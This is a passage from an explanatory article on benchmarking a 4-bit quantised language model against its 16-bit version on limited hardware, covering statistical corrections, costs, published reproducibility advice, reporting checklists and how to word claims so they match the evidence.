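So far she has tested a 4-bit copy of model A. To estimate how the released model would score, she can rent a larger machine, run the 16-bit version on a random subset of the same problems, and subtract the copy's score on that subset from the 16-bit version's score. She can then add the difference to the copy's score on the full set.

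On 100 problems, suppose the 16-bit version solves six that the copy missed and misses five that the copy solved. The difference is +1.0 point, and the corrected estimate is

$$80.0\% + 1.0\% = 81.0\%.$$

She uses the difference because the subset may be easier or harder than the full set. If the copy scored 83% on these 100 problems and the reference scored 84%, 84% would be too high an estimate for all 500.

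The weak point is the precision of the correction. With about 10% of the problems flipping, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{100}} = 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −5 to +7 points. The subset could have revealed a badly damaged copy, but it can't confirm a loss of one or two points, or rule one out.

The corrected figure may be the worse estimate. If 4-bit weights lower model A's score by one or two points, as they usually do, the uncorrected 80.0% is too low by that much, while the correction introduces a typical error of about 3 points. She should publish the 4-bit copy's 80.0% as the main result and report the subset result, with its interval, as a check.

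A flip rate of 10% is also somewhat low. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, 4-bit copies of an 8B and a 24B model flipped on 13% and 11% of questions. The original 8B model flipped on only 1% to 3% when they reran it or changed the hardware or software. These were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and reasoning models with sampled chains of thought will probably flip more often. A flip rate of 20% would raise the standard error to 4.5 points.

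For a model of this size, testing only the subset saves too little money to be worthwhile. Marie rented a machine with 96 GB of graphics memory for $1.49 an hour in early 2026. If the model generates 1,000 tokens a second on it, 100 problems take 20 minutes and cost about 50 cents, and all 500 take 100 minutes and cost $2.50. Running all 500 lowers the standard error to 1.4 points and gives a reference score that needs no correction. The subset makes more sense for a model like Qwen3.5 397B, which takes about 800 GB at 16 bits. Even when quantised, the two large models took 10 to 20 hours per file to test on 750 questions, according to The Kaitchup, using H200 cards rented at $2.59 an hour.

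### Published advice and what it costs

The main recommendations vary a lot in price. These are the costs on her card:

| Advice | Cost |
|---|---|
| At least ten runs on small benchmarks (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | About 6 hours per model for one AIME, at 15,000 tokens per answer |
| FP32 for a single greedy run (Yuan and colleagues) | Twice the memory and time |
| Reasoning length reported beside accuracy (Lian and colleagues) | Nothing |
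| An easy benchmark first (Marie) | About 3 hours for MATH-500, at 4,000 tokens per answer |

She has time to run an AIME ten times, because that takes less time than running her 500 problems once. She doesn't have time to tune the settings for each model as well, because trying ten settings on the 500 problems would take ten nights per model.

Yuan and colleagues prefer sampling several runs and reporting the mean accuracy, error bars and average length. If the budget allows only one greedy run, they advise using FP32. Model B's weights alone would need 30.5 GB in FP32, too much for a 24 GB card. LayerCast, the researchers' vLLM patch, keeps them at 15.3 GB by storing them at 16 bits. In their tests with LayerCast, the distilled Qwen 7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in all six hardware set-ups, exactly as in full FP32, while its BF16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%.

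That 43.3% is repeatable, but it's a poor guide to how the model performs in normal use. With 64 sampled answers per question, the same model averaged about 54% in FP32. On MATH-500 it scored about 91% with sampling and 87% with greedy decoding. LayerCast is therefore most useful for checking whether a software change altered the output. To measure ability, our researcher is better off with sampling and more questions.

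Reporting reasoning length needs no extra measurement because the program has already counted the tokens, and the length can matter a great deal to users. Lian and colleagues simulated longer reasoning on an H100 card handling 64 requests at once. When the reasoning was 10% longer, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 1,400 seconds to begin showing an answer, up from at least 1,050.

### What to report

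A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what it can support:

- the exact model file, its maker and checksum, and the format the developer released
- the software version, graphics card and cache precision
- the prompt template, every decoding setting, the output limit, and any settings she tried and dropped
- where the questions came from, how she chose them, and the number of answers to each
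- the scores, the interval for the difference, and how many questions both models solved, only one solved, or neither solved
- the average reasoning length and the share of answers that reached the limit
- the full outputs, or at least the result on each question

When each question has several answers, the interval has to treat the question as the unit. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping all five attempts at each task together. Intervals that treated the attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower, which would have made the results look more certain than they were.

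The wording of the claim needs the same care as the numbers. Here are two claims from the worked plan and one that a reader might draw from García-Carrasco and colleagues' results:

| Too broad | Matched to the evidence |
|---|---|
| Model A is better at mathematics than model B. | A 4-bit copy of model A solved 5.0 points more of 500 contest problems than model B at 16 bits (95% interval 1.0 to 9.0), with one answer each at the developers' recommended settings. |
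| Quantisation doesn't hurt model A. | On 100 problems, we found no large difference between the 4-bit copy and the 16-bit version. A loss of up to about 7 points remains possible. |
| A 9B model works as well at 4 bits as at 16. | On fifteen data-engineering tasks with five attempts each, the 4-bit file succeeded 60 times and the 16-bit model 61 times, at one decoding setting. |

### Do these standards shut people out?

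If reviewers expect ten runs, a 16-bit reference and several settings for every result, a student with one GPU often can't comply, though a company with a cluster can. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reproducibility may take more computation, which would also increase the environmental impact. Losing evaluators with small budgets would be a pity, because few others test the files that people actually download. The Kaitchup points out that people race to be first to publish GGUF versions of a new model and have little incentive to spend days testing them.

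The objection is right about fixed minimums. A rule of ten runs makes sense for a 30-question contest, but much less sense for a set of 500 problems, where it would take our researcher ten nights per model. The objection is weaker against the rest of the advice. Most of the reporting list is free, and a full reference run for a 32B model costs a few dollars at the rental price above. One card can also handle a lot of work, as García-Carrasco and colleagues showed with 3,600 scored attempts on theirs.

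An evaluator with one card still can't prove that a loss is very small. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it took 20,282 questions and a reference running on eight H100 cards. Reviewers shouldn't ask for such proof unless the evaluator claims that the loss is that small. If she publishes her result on each question, someone with a larger machine can add the reference run later, and others can add more questions with the same file and settings.
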